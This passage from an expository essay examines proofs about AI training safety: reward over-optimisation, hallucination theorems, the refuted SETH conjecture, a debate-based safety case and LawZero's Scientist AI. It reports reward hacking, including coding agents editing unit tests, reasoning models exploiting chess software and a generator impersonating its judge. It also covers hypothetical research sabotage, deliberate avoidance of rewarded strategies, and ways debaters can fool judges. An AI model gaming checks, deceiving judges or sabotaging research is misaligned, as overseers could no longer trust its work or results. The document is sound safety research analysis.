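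Maier and colleagues rely on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In these theorems, the result of strong optimisation depends on whether the gap between proxy and goal has a heavier tail than the goal itself. If it does, optimisation can become useless or harmful. Maier and colleagues argue that this is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, that nobody can find in advance the point where optimisation starts to fail, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation to avoid losing control of their systems.

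The claim about the default is the weak step. Nobody knows how heavy the tails are for a frontier model, as they admit, and the small reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed. A developer can also collect fresh human ratings during training and stop when they fall, without having to predict when that will happen. But this works only for faults that raters notice, and stopping could come too late if the change is sudden and the harm irreversible.

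Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that a very capable agent's proxy reward must contain a minimum number of bits of information about the true reward if average performance is to stay above a safety threshold. They assume that the agent knows its environment, maximises the proxy perfectly and is judged only on outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the benchmark for optimising an arbitrary reward is 0.01, and a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome with probability at most one in a million. The minimum is then 2.3 million bits. One human choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so reaching it would take over two million comparisons, a large but not impossible number.

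Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be astronomically larger, since describing a single outcome might take terabytes. Their main theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. They prove another version in which groups of similar outcomes share a reward, but how far people's preferences generalise is an empirical question that can't be answered by either theorem.

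### Which remedies have proofs behind them

Limiting optimisation has the strongest proofs. A penalty and a cap on the KL divergence are two ways of setting the same limit, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves. A cap restricts every behaviour, whatever the errors in the reward model. If the reference policy does something with probability q and the new policy does it with probability α, the KL divergence is at least

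α ln(α/q) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − q))

For behaviour that occurs once in a million answers, a KL divergence cap of 0.1 nats therefore keeps α below about 1.2%, and a cap of 1 nat keeps it below about 10%. At 10 nats the limit is 76%, which is too high to offer much assurance of safety. Best-of-n sampling with n = 60,000 also has a KL divergence of about 10 nats, but its limit is 6%, because it can only choose from the n samples. The KL divergence alone is therefore a poor measure of risk, and Gao and colleagues likewise advise against using it to compare methods.

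Like the bounds on average error, this guarantee covers only prompts from the source the developer used to measure q and the KL divergence, so it doesn't cover prompts found by a deliberate search for jailbreaks. The developer also has to know how far to optimise. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, optimising even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point if the optimisation pressure is low enough. Their proof shows that a suitable level of pressure exists but doesn't give that level for a real system.

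Proofs give more limited support for improving the reward model. The sample-size bounds show that more comparisons help if they cover the relevant answers, but the constants in the bounds are enormous. Skalse and colleagues' theorem rules out complete safety for any proxy that ranks policies even slightly differently from the true reward. The evidence that larger reward models and more data delay over-optimisation comes mostly from experiments.

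Checkable rewards, which a program assigns, don't have the errors of a learned score, and the compression bound for verifiable rewards guarantees that a high pass rate carries over to new problems of the same kind. (For tasks that no program can check, one proposal is to reward the winner of a debate between two models.) The bound doesn't show that a model that passes the check has done the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes hacks that exploit a flawed reward from those that exploit a badly constrained environment, and making the reward checkable doesn't fix the environment. Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of coding agents that modified unit tests to improve their results. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the game's software to register a win. An assessor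 who accepts the bound on the pass rate still has to find out whether the model could pass without doing the task.

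## Proofs that language models must sometimes state falsehoods

The best-known theorem about what training can't achieve in language models concerns hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model makes up. It applies to models that closely imitate their training text, and a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer.

### The theorem and its idea of calibration

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied facts that follow no rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model can't work out such a fact, whereas it can work out that 17 is less than 252,395 even if nobody ever wrote that down. To make the setting as favourable to true output as possible, they assumed that every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, that the documents are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that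 no prompt misleads the model.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Kalai and Vempala apply this idea to the claims a model generates. Let p(y) be the probability that a new document from the source makes claim y, and g(y) the probability that the model makes it. The model is calibrated if, for every number z, the claims with g(y) = z have an average p(y) of z. Its miscalibration M is the total variation distance between g and the distribution obtained by replacing each p(y) with the average p over all claims that have the same g(y). M is zero for a calibrated model.

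Let S be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of documents n. Let F be the ratio of true claims to false ones. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

share of false claims ≥ S − M − 3F/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The theorem holds for any training algorithm. Its main assumption is that, given the training data, every claim that doesn't appear in it is equally likely to be true.

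### Why facts that appear once matter

The proof uses a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how often the next observation will be something new. If one document is removed from the training data at random, its fact is new to the remaining documents exactly when that fact appeared only once, which happens with probability S. The next document from the source should therefore contain a new fact with a probability of about S.

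A calibrated model has to give unseen claims a total probability of about S. Calibration allows it to average probabilities within a group of claims, but unseen claims vastly outnumber the facts in the training data, so averaging can move very little probability from unseen claims to those facts. Almost all unseen claims are false, and the model can't tell which ones are true, so the share of its claims that are false will be about S.

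A model that only repeats facts from its training data makes no false claims, but its miscalibration is about S, which reduces the lower bound on its rate of false claims to about zero. Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model whose rate of false claims is at most S, so a much higher lower bound can't hold in general. With probability 1 − S, that model picks at random from the facts it has seen, and otherwise it picks at random from the unseen claims. It would be useless because it would mention Einstein's birthday no more often than a stranger's.

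### An example with birthdays

Suppose that the training data contain a million statements of people's birthdays, with 16 statements for each of 50,000 famous people and one for each of 200,000 other people. S is 200,000 divided by a million, or 20%, so a calibrated model should get about 20% of its birthday statements wrong. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people, 80% of whom appear only once.

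The 2023 theorem can't prove this for birthdays. Each true birthday has 364 false alternatives, so F is 1/364, and with δ = 0.01 the third term is 0.82. The lower bound is then negative and therefore vacuous. For lunches, false claims outnumber true ones by so much that the third term hardly matters.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that works for birthdays. It also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". With 99% probability, the error rate is at least

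S − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − c

where c is a simpler measure of miscalibration. For a calibrated model, this gives at least 7.7% with a million statements and 18% with a hundred million, if S is 20% in both cases.

### Generating text and recognising errors

The same paper proves a more general result, that a calibrated model which can't recognise errors will also generate them. Consider a test in which half the items are valid text from the source and half are errors chosen uniformly from E possible ones. The model can take this test if we count an item as "accepted" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. With V for the number of possible valid texts,

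generation error rate ≥ 2 × test error rate − V/E − c

Here c is the difference between the share of the source's text that the model accepts and the share of its own output that it accepts.

For the proof, suppose the model accepts a share a of the errors and rejects a share b of the valid text. It gives each accepted error a probability above 1/E, so it generates accepted errors with total probability of at least a. Rejected items make up at least b − c of its output. Each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the valid ones account for at most V/E, and the rest, at least b − c − V/E, must be errors. The test error rate is (a + b)/2, so adding the two amounts of error gives the theorem.

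Some errors come from missing facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which no improvement in reasoning would reveal. Others come from a weak model, and a better model can avoid them. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" after "She lost it and was completely out of". If the prompts start with "She" and "He" equally often, it must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably.

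### Why pretraining leads to calibration

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower its loss on predicting text. If the model could lower its loss further by multiplying the probabilities of all accepted items by some factor and rescaling the rest, it hasn't reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues show that c equals the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to this factor, so c is zero at a minimum if the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

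This argument shows that a zero gradient has a consequence for behaviour, which the convergence theorems for gradient descent and Adam don't show. However, the loss here is averaged over the source. A network that had memorised its training text could have a zero gradient on that text and still be badly calibrated for the source, so the argument also needs the model to generalise.

OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit the argument. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But calibration over four answer choices is much simpler than the calibration in the 2023 theorem, which Kalai and Vempala concede is intractable to measure for many models.

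### Declining to answer

In the birthday example, suppose the developer trains the model to say "I don't know" about anyone whose birthday isn't in its training data. The source always states a birthday, so the model now predicts about 20% of the source's text badly. Its c rises to about 0.2, and the lower bound falls to zero. Most users would prefer this model because it no longer states false birthdays, even though it is worse at predicting text.

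A model that declines to answer when it is unsure may judge its own confidence very well. It is miscalibrated only in the theorem's sense, because it says "I don't know" more often than the source does.

Measurements from autumn 2026 show how much deployed models differ in this respect. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them 3,000 factual questions without letting them use tools (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, so declining to answer lowers the rate. The figures below come from the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) or are derived from figures in it. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated using its overall score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

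| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59% in November. The rate also depends on the questions. Argon's was 15% on an earlier set, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), while GPT-6 Astra's barely changed, from 51% to 50%.

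These results neither confirm nor contradict the theorem. Predicting a rate would require S for the facts behind the questions, which can't be calculated without the developers' training data, and the models have all had further training that can reduce calibration. But Argon failed to answer about half the questions correctly and still gave wrong answers to only 2%, so a model can have a large gap in its knowledge without stating many falsehoods. Argon might have guessed some answers correctly if it had declined less often. A model that always declined would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate means little without the accuracy.

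### Tests that reward guessing

Models still often guess when they could decline to answer, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

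They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a stated share t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure would expect to lose one point by answering. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

The mathematics proves only which answer maximises a score. Whether benchmarks cause developers to build models that guess is an empirical question. It is plausible that they do, but Google's models decline to answer far more often than their rivals while competing on many of the same benchmarks, so developers have some choice. Incentives are also changing a little. Artificial Analysis (2026) now bases 10% of its overall index on accuracy on these factual questions and another 5% on avoiding hallucination.

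### Stronger claims of impossibility

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions those cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. They give this counterexample in response to several publications that call hallucination inevitable, including a 2024 *Scientific American* article headlined "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating". Kalai and Vempala had already warned in 2023 that their theorem does not make hallucination inevitable.

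A weak version of the claim is true. A language model normally assigns every string of text a probability above zero, so each false sentence has some chance of appearing, but that chance can be far too small to matter.

Other proofs depend on what the model is required to do. Kalai and colleagues cite theorems by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. The second outcome is acceptable for an assistant, which doesn't need to be able to say every true thing. Arguments from computability have a similar gap. No program can correctly decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but a program that may decline to answer doesn't have to be wrong about any of them.

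The theorem also does little to excuse invented references. One of Kalai and Vempala's examples of harm is a US court case in which lawyers were fined $5,000 for citing cases that a chatbot had made up. But published articles tend to appear many times in training data, so S is low for them and the theorem does not predict that models will invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause. The theorem is most useful to assessors as a reason to test models on facts that someone probably wrote down only once, such as details about private individuals.

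### When a theorem's assumption turns out to be false

Researchers can at least check the assumptions about birthdays against real data. Other impossibility results depend on unproved mathematical conjectures, and in October 2026 one of the most widely used turned out to be false.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is a conjecture about k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most k of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to SETH, for every ε above zero there is some k for which no algorithm can solve k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

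Researchers used SETH to prove lower limits on the computation needed for training. *On the Fine-Grained Complexity of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2017) showed that, for certain networks with n units, computing the gradient on m examples takes nearly n × m steps. Alman and Song published bounds for language models in 2024. *RoPE Attention Can Be Trained in Almost Linear Time* (2024) considers attention, the part of a Transformer that compares each token with the others, which takes about n² comparisons for n tokens. Assuming SETH, which it calls "widely accepted", the paper proves that no algorithm can compute the gradient in n^(2−q) steps, for any fixed q above zero, if the numbers involved are large enough.

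The computer scientist Lance Fortnow had judged in 2016, in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, that nobody was likely to disprove such assumptions soon. Ten years later he described the refutation on the same blog, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An algorithm from OpenAI solves k-SAT, for every fixed k, in a number of steps that grows roughly like

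2^(O(n log log n/√(log n)))

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, so SETH is false. OpenAI supplied a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound, and Anthropic released its own refutation. By late November there was also an elementary refutation, which Cook describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

The theorems about gradients still prove that if SETH holds, fast algorithms don't exist. But since SETH doesn't hold, they no longer give any reason to think that fast algorithms are impossible. They don't show that fast algorithms exist either, because, as Fortnow points out, the failure of a hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false.

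Part of the proof may still hold. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) derives some of its lower bounds from the orthogonal vectors problem, which asks whether a collection of n vectors contains a perpendicular pair. SETH implied that this problem takes nearly n² steps, and a fast enough algorithm for attention would solve it faster. The second claim doesn't depend on SETH, so someone could restate the result by assuming directly that the orthogonal vectors problem is hard, though SETH no longer supports that assumption.

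The refutation doesn't by itself reduce the computation needed for training. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the exponent is still about 0.97n for a million variables, and it falls to half of n only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat existing solvers. If a safety argument had relied on these theorems to show that an attacker lacked the computing power to retrain a model, it would have lost its proof in October, even though retraining would have taken as much computation as before.

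## Training by debate: a safety case that rests on learning theory

Debate, a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people can't answer themselves, also draws on complexity theory. Two models argue about an answer, a person judges the argument, and training rewards the winner. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer could build a safety case on this method. The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describe their sketch as the first whose central evidence is theory about training instead of test results.

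### The agent and the risk

The system in the sketch is a slightly superhuman language model that does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy answers developers' questions and can't run code. Another copy, the agent, works in an offline datacentre. Developers send the agent a research question, and it runs for perhaps 12 hours, doing work that would take people one to two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and they then reset the datacentre.

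The main danger is sabotage. The agent might fake data, set up misleading experiments or hide bugs in its code, and the company might then rely on the false results. Checking everything by hand would be slow, and some of the work may be too hard for people to check. The company therefore uses debate to train the agent to be honest, which in the sketch means giving correct answers.

### Debate as a training game

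In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the basic game. Two debaters take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

The main theoretical result in "AI Safety via Debate" concerns a judge who can do only short calculations. Without a debate, such a judge can settle questions in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. With a debate between perfect players, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes an enormous amount of time.

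A typical PSPACE question is who wins a board game from a given position. The first player wins if it has a move that leaves it a good answer to every reply, and so on to the end of the game. With 10 options at each of 20 moves, there are 10²⁰ possible games. But if both players play perfectly, the judge needs to see only one game to learn who wins.

Perfect play in a debate may take far more computation than any real model has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps. But a debater has to write out its whole argument in a form that people could judge, which for a large piece of software would mean documenting every line.

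### Obfuscated arguments

A debate would take less work if a debater broke its claim into subclaims and let the opponent dispute one of them, and this was repeated until the disputed point was small enough for a person to check. But a dishonest debater can exploit these rules.

Suppose that x is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but no publicly known method finds its factors quickly on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest opponent knows that at least one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which, so it will probably dispute a true one and lose. In an obfuscated argument like this one, both sides know that there is a flaw but neither can find it. Such arguments have also arisen unplanned in experiments.

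### What prover–estimator debate proves

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw:

1. The prover answers a question and breaks its argument into q subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses a subclaim and states whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
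4. The next round is about that subclaim, which the prover breaks down again.
5. In the last round, a person judges a claim that is small enough to check.

The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover correctly named the direction of the error. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first guess. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

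If one subclaim in ten is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The one the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimator is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If the prover uses the same trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so obfuscation helps the prover very little.

The main theorem shows that an honest prover receives an average reward of at least (1 − ε)/n, where n is the length of the question in bits. A prover that answers a share p of questions correctly receives at most p/n + η on average against a suitable estimator, and giving the estimator more computation can make η smaller. Once η is much smaller than ε/n, a prover must answer nearly all questions correctly to get close to the maximum reward. A second theorem makes this precise by showing that, in every approximate equilibrium where the prover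 commits to its strategy first, it answers more than a share 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly.

The honest prover's guarantee assumes that the prover knows the correct answer to every subclaim in its argument and that the argument is stable, meaning that changing the subclaims' probabilities by less than ε changes the conclusion's probability by less than ε/2. An argument that fails if any of its ten subclaims is false is unstable, because lowering each subclaim's probability from 100% to 95% lowers the conclusion's to 60%. If the conclusion needs only six of eleven independent pieces of evidence, the same change lowers its probability by less than 0.001%. Long mathematical proofs resemble the first case, and well-supported scientific findings resemble the second. When a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it, which makes the system less useful but doesn't let false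 claims through.

The theorem's constants are a serious problem. The limit on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(2q), where q is about c(8/ε)ᶜ for a full argument of nᶜ steps. Suppose the developer wants 96% correct answers, so ε is 0.01, and the full argument has n² steps. Ignoring hidden constants, q is 1.28 million, and 2^(2q) has about 770,000 digits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can treat this factor as a constant because it doesn't grow with n. A far smaller estimator may be good enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

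The proof also gives no practical way to find the estimator. It constructs one by online gradient descent, correcting the probabilities whenever the prover could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain.

Like Adam's convergence proof, this proof had to be corrected. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

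### The four claims

Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch with this protocol in mind. Their safety case has four main claims, each of which combines mathematics with assumptions and measurements:

| Claim | Theorem | Assumption | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the game | Good strategies exist | Training finds them, and the agent explores enough | Whether more training still raises the reward |
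| Good play means mostly correct answers | A near-optimal prover is nearly always right | Arguments are stable, and a complete debate would reach the truth | Systematic errors by judges |
| The agent stays honest in deployment | Regret bounds for convex losses | Neural networks do about as well | How often retraining happens, and whether it reaches every copy |
| The setting tolerates the remaining errors | Simple probability, given an error rate | Errors don't build up across separate runs | How many bad actions sabotage would take |

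Buhl and colleagues don't think the argument is strong with current techniques. They offer it mainly to identify the research that is missing.

### Reaching the equilibrium

In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own policy. The developer can tell that training has settled when the reward stops rising. But this is evidence only of a local equilibrium, in which small changes to the weights no longer help. The theorem about correct answers requires a global equilibrium.

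Nobody has proved that gradient descent on a large network finds the global equilibrium. As weak evidence that it might, the sketch cites a proof that a computer can solve such games quickly if it can list every strategy in a table. The evidence is weak because nobody can list every possible argument. The sketch expresses hope for theorems that apply to realistic training methods, but the first results on learning are discouraging. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn the judge's standards from its verdicts. It constructs problems that opposing debaters can never learn but cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

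Training can also settle too early because it reinforces only what the model tries. Suppose the agent's usual kind of argument wins 60% of debates and a more honest kind would win 90%, but the agent uses the more honest kind only once in a billion debates on average. Over ten million training debates, there is a 99% chance that the agent never tries it. The reward then levels off at 60%, which makes training look complete.

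The developer therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that no untried strategy would earn much more reward. Learning theory provides one for small problems. With ten options and rewards between 0 and 1, trying each option about 1,200 times is enough to estimate every average reward to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. But if the options are arguments of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ of them, which is too many to try each one.

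A model might also avoid a strategy deliberately, so that training doesn't reinforce it. This would look the same as bad luck from the reward curve alone. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of exploration guarantees a major gap. Their ideas for closing it include comparing the agent's reward with what a trusted model achieves by picking the best of many attempts, and training the estimator further to see whether the prover's reward then falls. They argue that the problem is at least well defined, because the developer only has to show that the agent isn't giving up reward, without defining "scheming".

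The guarantee is useful only if the reward is right. In the earlier example, where a reward model overrated a nonsense answer, more thorough exploration would have made the policy worse.

### What debate training has achieved

In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported that such training raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points. The most informative test so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, the same model played both a generator, which wrote a solution, and a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The generator's reward was the share of eight judge votes that it won, and the critic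 got the rest. The team used the correct answers only for evaluation.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Reward from the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but its effect later in training matters more. Without a critic, the reward kept rising after the peak while accuracy fell. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability would be valuable to developers who lack correct answers and so can't tell when to stop training.

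The team also looked for signs of an equilibrium by matching generators and critics from slightly different stages of training. Both sides improved at first, but after about 40% of the run the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear cycles, which suggests a local equilibrium. It probably wasn't the best one, because accuracy levelled off below what the correct answers made possible. In a separate test, a critic trained on correct labels learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth.

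These results also depended on limiting each critique to 50 to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate without training helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

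Unlike Kenton and colleagues, Guan and Hou (2026) used the prover–estimator protocol in *When Debate Fails*, with Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 0.6, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives don't automatically produce strategies that a model can learn, though they don't regard this as a refutation of the theory. Their prover barely changed from its starting point, so the experiment shows how hard the protocol is to train but little about its equilibrium.

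### From good play to correct answers

Nobody can directly check whether a superhuman agent's answers are correct. The sketch therefore compares them with an imaginary complete debate, which follows every argument and counterargument to the end and has a judge decide each branch. The protocol's theorem is supposed to guarantee that the trained agent gives nearly the same answers as this debate would produce.

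Even a complete debate might not reach the truth. Some knowledge comes from long experience and is hard to break into steps. A false argument could also survive if it used a word in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere, because each judge sees only the end of one branch. Prover–estimator debate does not catch this trick, though some other debate protocols do.

Human judges can also be wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total, who judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but it didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be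 chance. The AI results matter for the sketch because its everyday judge is a model that imitates human judgement.

An accuracy of 57.6% might be enough if the errors were random, because training averages over many verdicts. Similarly, a majority of 1,001 independent judges, each right 57.6% of the time, would almost always be right. But averaging doesn't remove errors that most judges share.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured one such error. They had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's opinion. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The team had kept only debates in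 which the rhetoric swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect may be smaller, although training would also select whatever sways the judge.

A few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some problems the debaters could learn after d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts cause on the order of d × k mistakes. Ignoring constants, if d = 20 and k = 1,000, that is about 20,000 mistakes, compared with about 1,200 for a comparable problem in ordinary online learning. These are worst cases, so they don't predict the result of a particular training run, but they rule out a general guarantee that rare judging errors cause only rare mistakes.

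Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case. They limit the agent to technical questions without value judgements. They also suggest giving judges better tools and adding rules that let debaters block claims that people tend to judge wrongly. Limiting the questions may not help much against rhetoric, since the detective stories were also purely factual.

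### Keeping the agent honest in deployment

An agent that was honest in training might behave differently on new kinds of task, so in the sketch the developer keeps training it during deployment. Debates evaluate every answer and action, and the developer updates the model after every k steps.

The relevant theory is online learning, which doesn't need the i.i.d. assumption behind most generalisation bounds. If the losses are convex, online gradient descent keeps regret (the extra loss compared with the best fixed choice) below a constant times √T over T rounds. This holds even if an adversary picks each loss after seeing the learner's choice.

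Suppose that regret over T tasks is at most 10√T, that each error adds 1 to regret, and that the best fixed policy makes no errors. Over a million tasks, the learner could make up to 10,000 errors, or 1%. Over a hundred million, it could make up to 100,000, or 0.1%. The total number of errors allowed therefore grows with the number of tasks, even though the allowed error rate falls.

The sketch bounds regret by O(ρk√T), where ρ is the largest possible loss from a single decision, k is the number of tasks between retrainings, and T is the total number of tasks. If ρ is 1 and we ignore the hidden constant, a regret of 10√T means retraining after every ten tasks. If the developer retrained only after every 1,000 tasks, the bound for a million tasks would be a million errors, which is vacuous because it allows an error on every task.

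This bound also assumes a perfect training objective. If the agent answers a share ε′ of tasks wrongly even at equilibrium, the sketch adds a term of ρε′T to the bound. With ε′ at 1%, the agent could make 1.1 million errors in a hundred million tasks, and the bound on the error rate would never fall below 1%.

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the developer has to assume that the bound holds for the agent. The developer could partly test this assumption by tracking how often the debates uncover an error in deployment, but errors that fool the judge wouldn't be counted.

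### How many errors the setting can absorb

For the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as the agent could make it. They argue that sabotage would take several bad actions in the same run, more than the agent could get away with. The offline datacentre and regular resets are meant to stop separate runs from building on each other.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose that a run has 1,000 actions, that 0.1% of all actions are bad, and that sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run. If the errors are independent, about one run in nine million has ten or more. But an agent could also take ten bad actions in every tenth run and none in the others, with the same average error rate. The average alone therefore guarantees only that at most one run in ten contains enough bad actions for sabotage.

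The sketch also requires the final paper to pass several debates in a row. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each debate, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing five. But if the same trick fooled the judge every time, the extra debates wouldn't reduce the risk.

### When one error is catastrophic

A falling error rate is good enough when each error costs little. Suppose that each task is worth 1 to the company and each error costs C. If there are at most 10√T errors in T tasks, the company is certain to make a net gain once T exceeds 100C². That takes more than 250,000 tasks if C is 50, and more than 10¹⁶ if C is ten million.

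This calculation is useless for irreversible catastrophes. The bound permits an error on the first task, and the total number of errors it permits keeps growing even as the error rate falls. Online learning corrects the agent after a mistake, which would be too late to prevent the catastrophe.

Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in such high-stakes settings, and that the most dangerous systems will probably be used in them. They hope, among other things, that people will misjudge the most severe harms less often, and that debates can screen candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. Suppose the agent proposes one candidate action per task, 0.1% of candidates would be catastrophic, and the developer accepts a 1% chance of a catastrophe across a hundred million tasks. The screen could then miss no more than one catastrophic action in ten million. To confirm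 this at 95% confidence, the developer would need to test the screen on about 30 million independent examples of catastrophic actions, and it would have to catch every one.

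## The Scientist AI proposal: a bound on the chance of training a dangerous predictor

Debate training rewards a model for convincing a judge. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system whose training never rewards an answer for its effect on anyone. They prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, rather than a limit on a proxy for harm such as average loss.

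Most of the team works at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first set out the design, called Scientist AI. Nobody can yet test the system that the theorem describes, because LawZero is still building it. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

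### Keeping claims apart from facts

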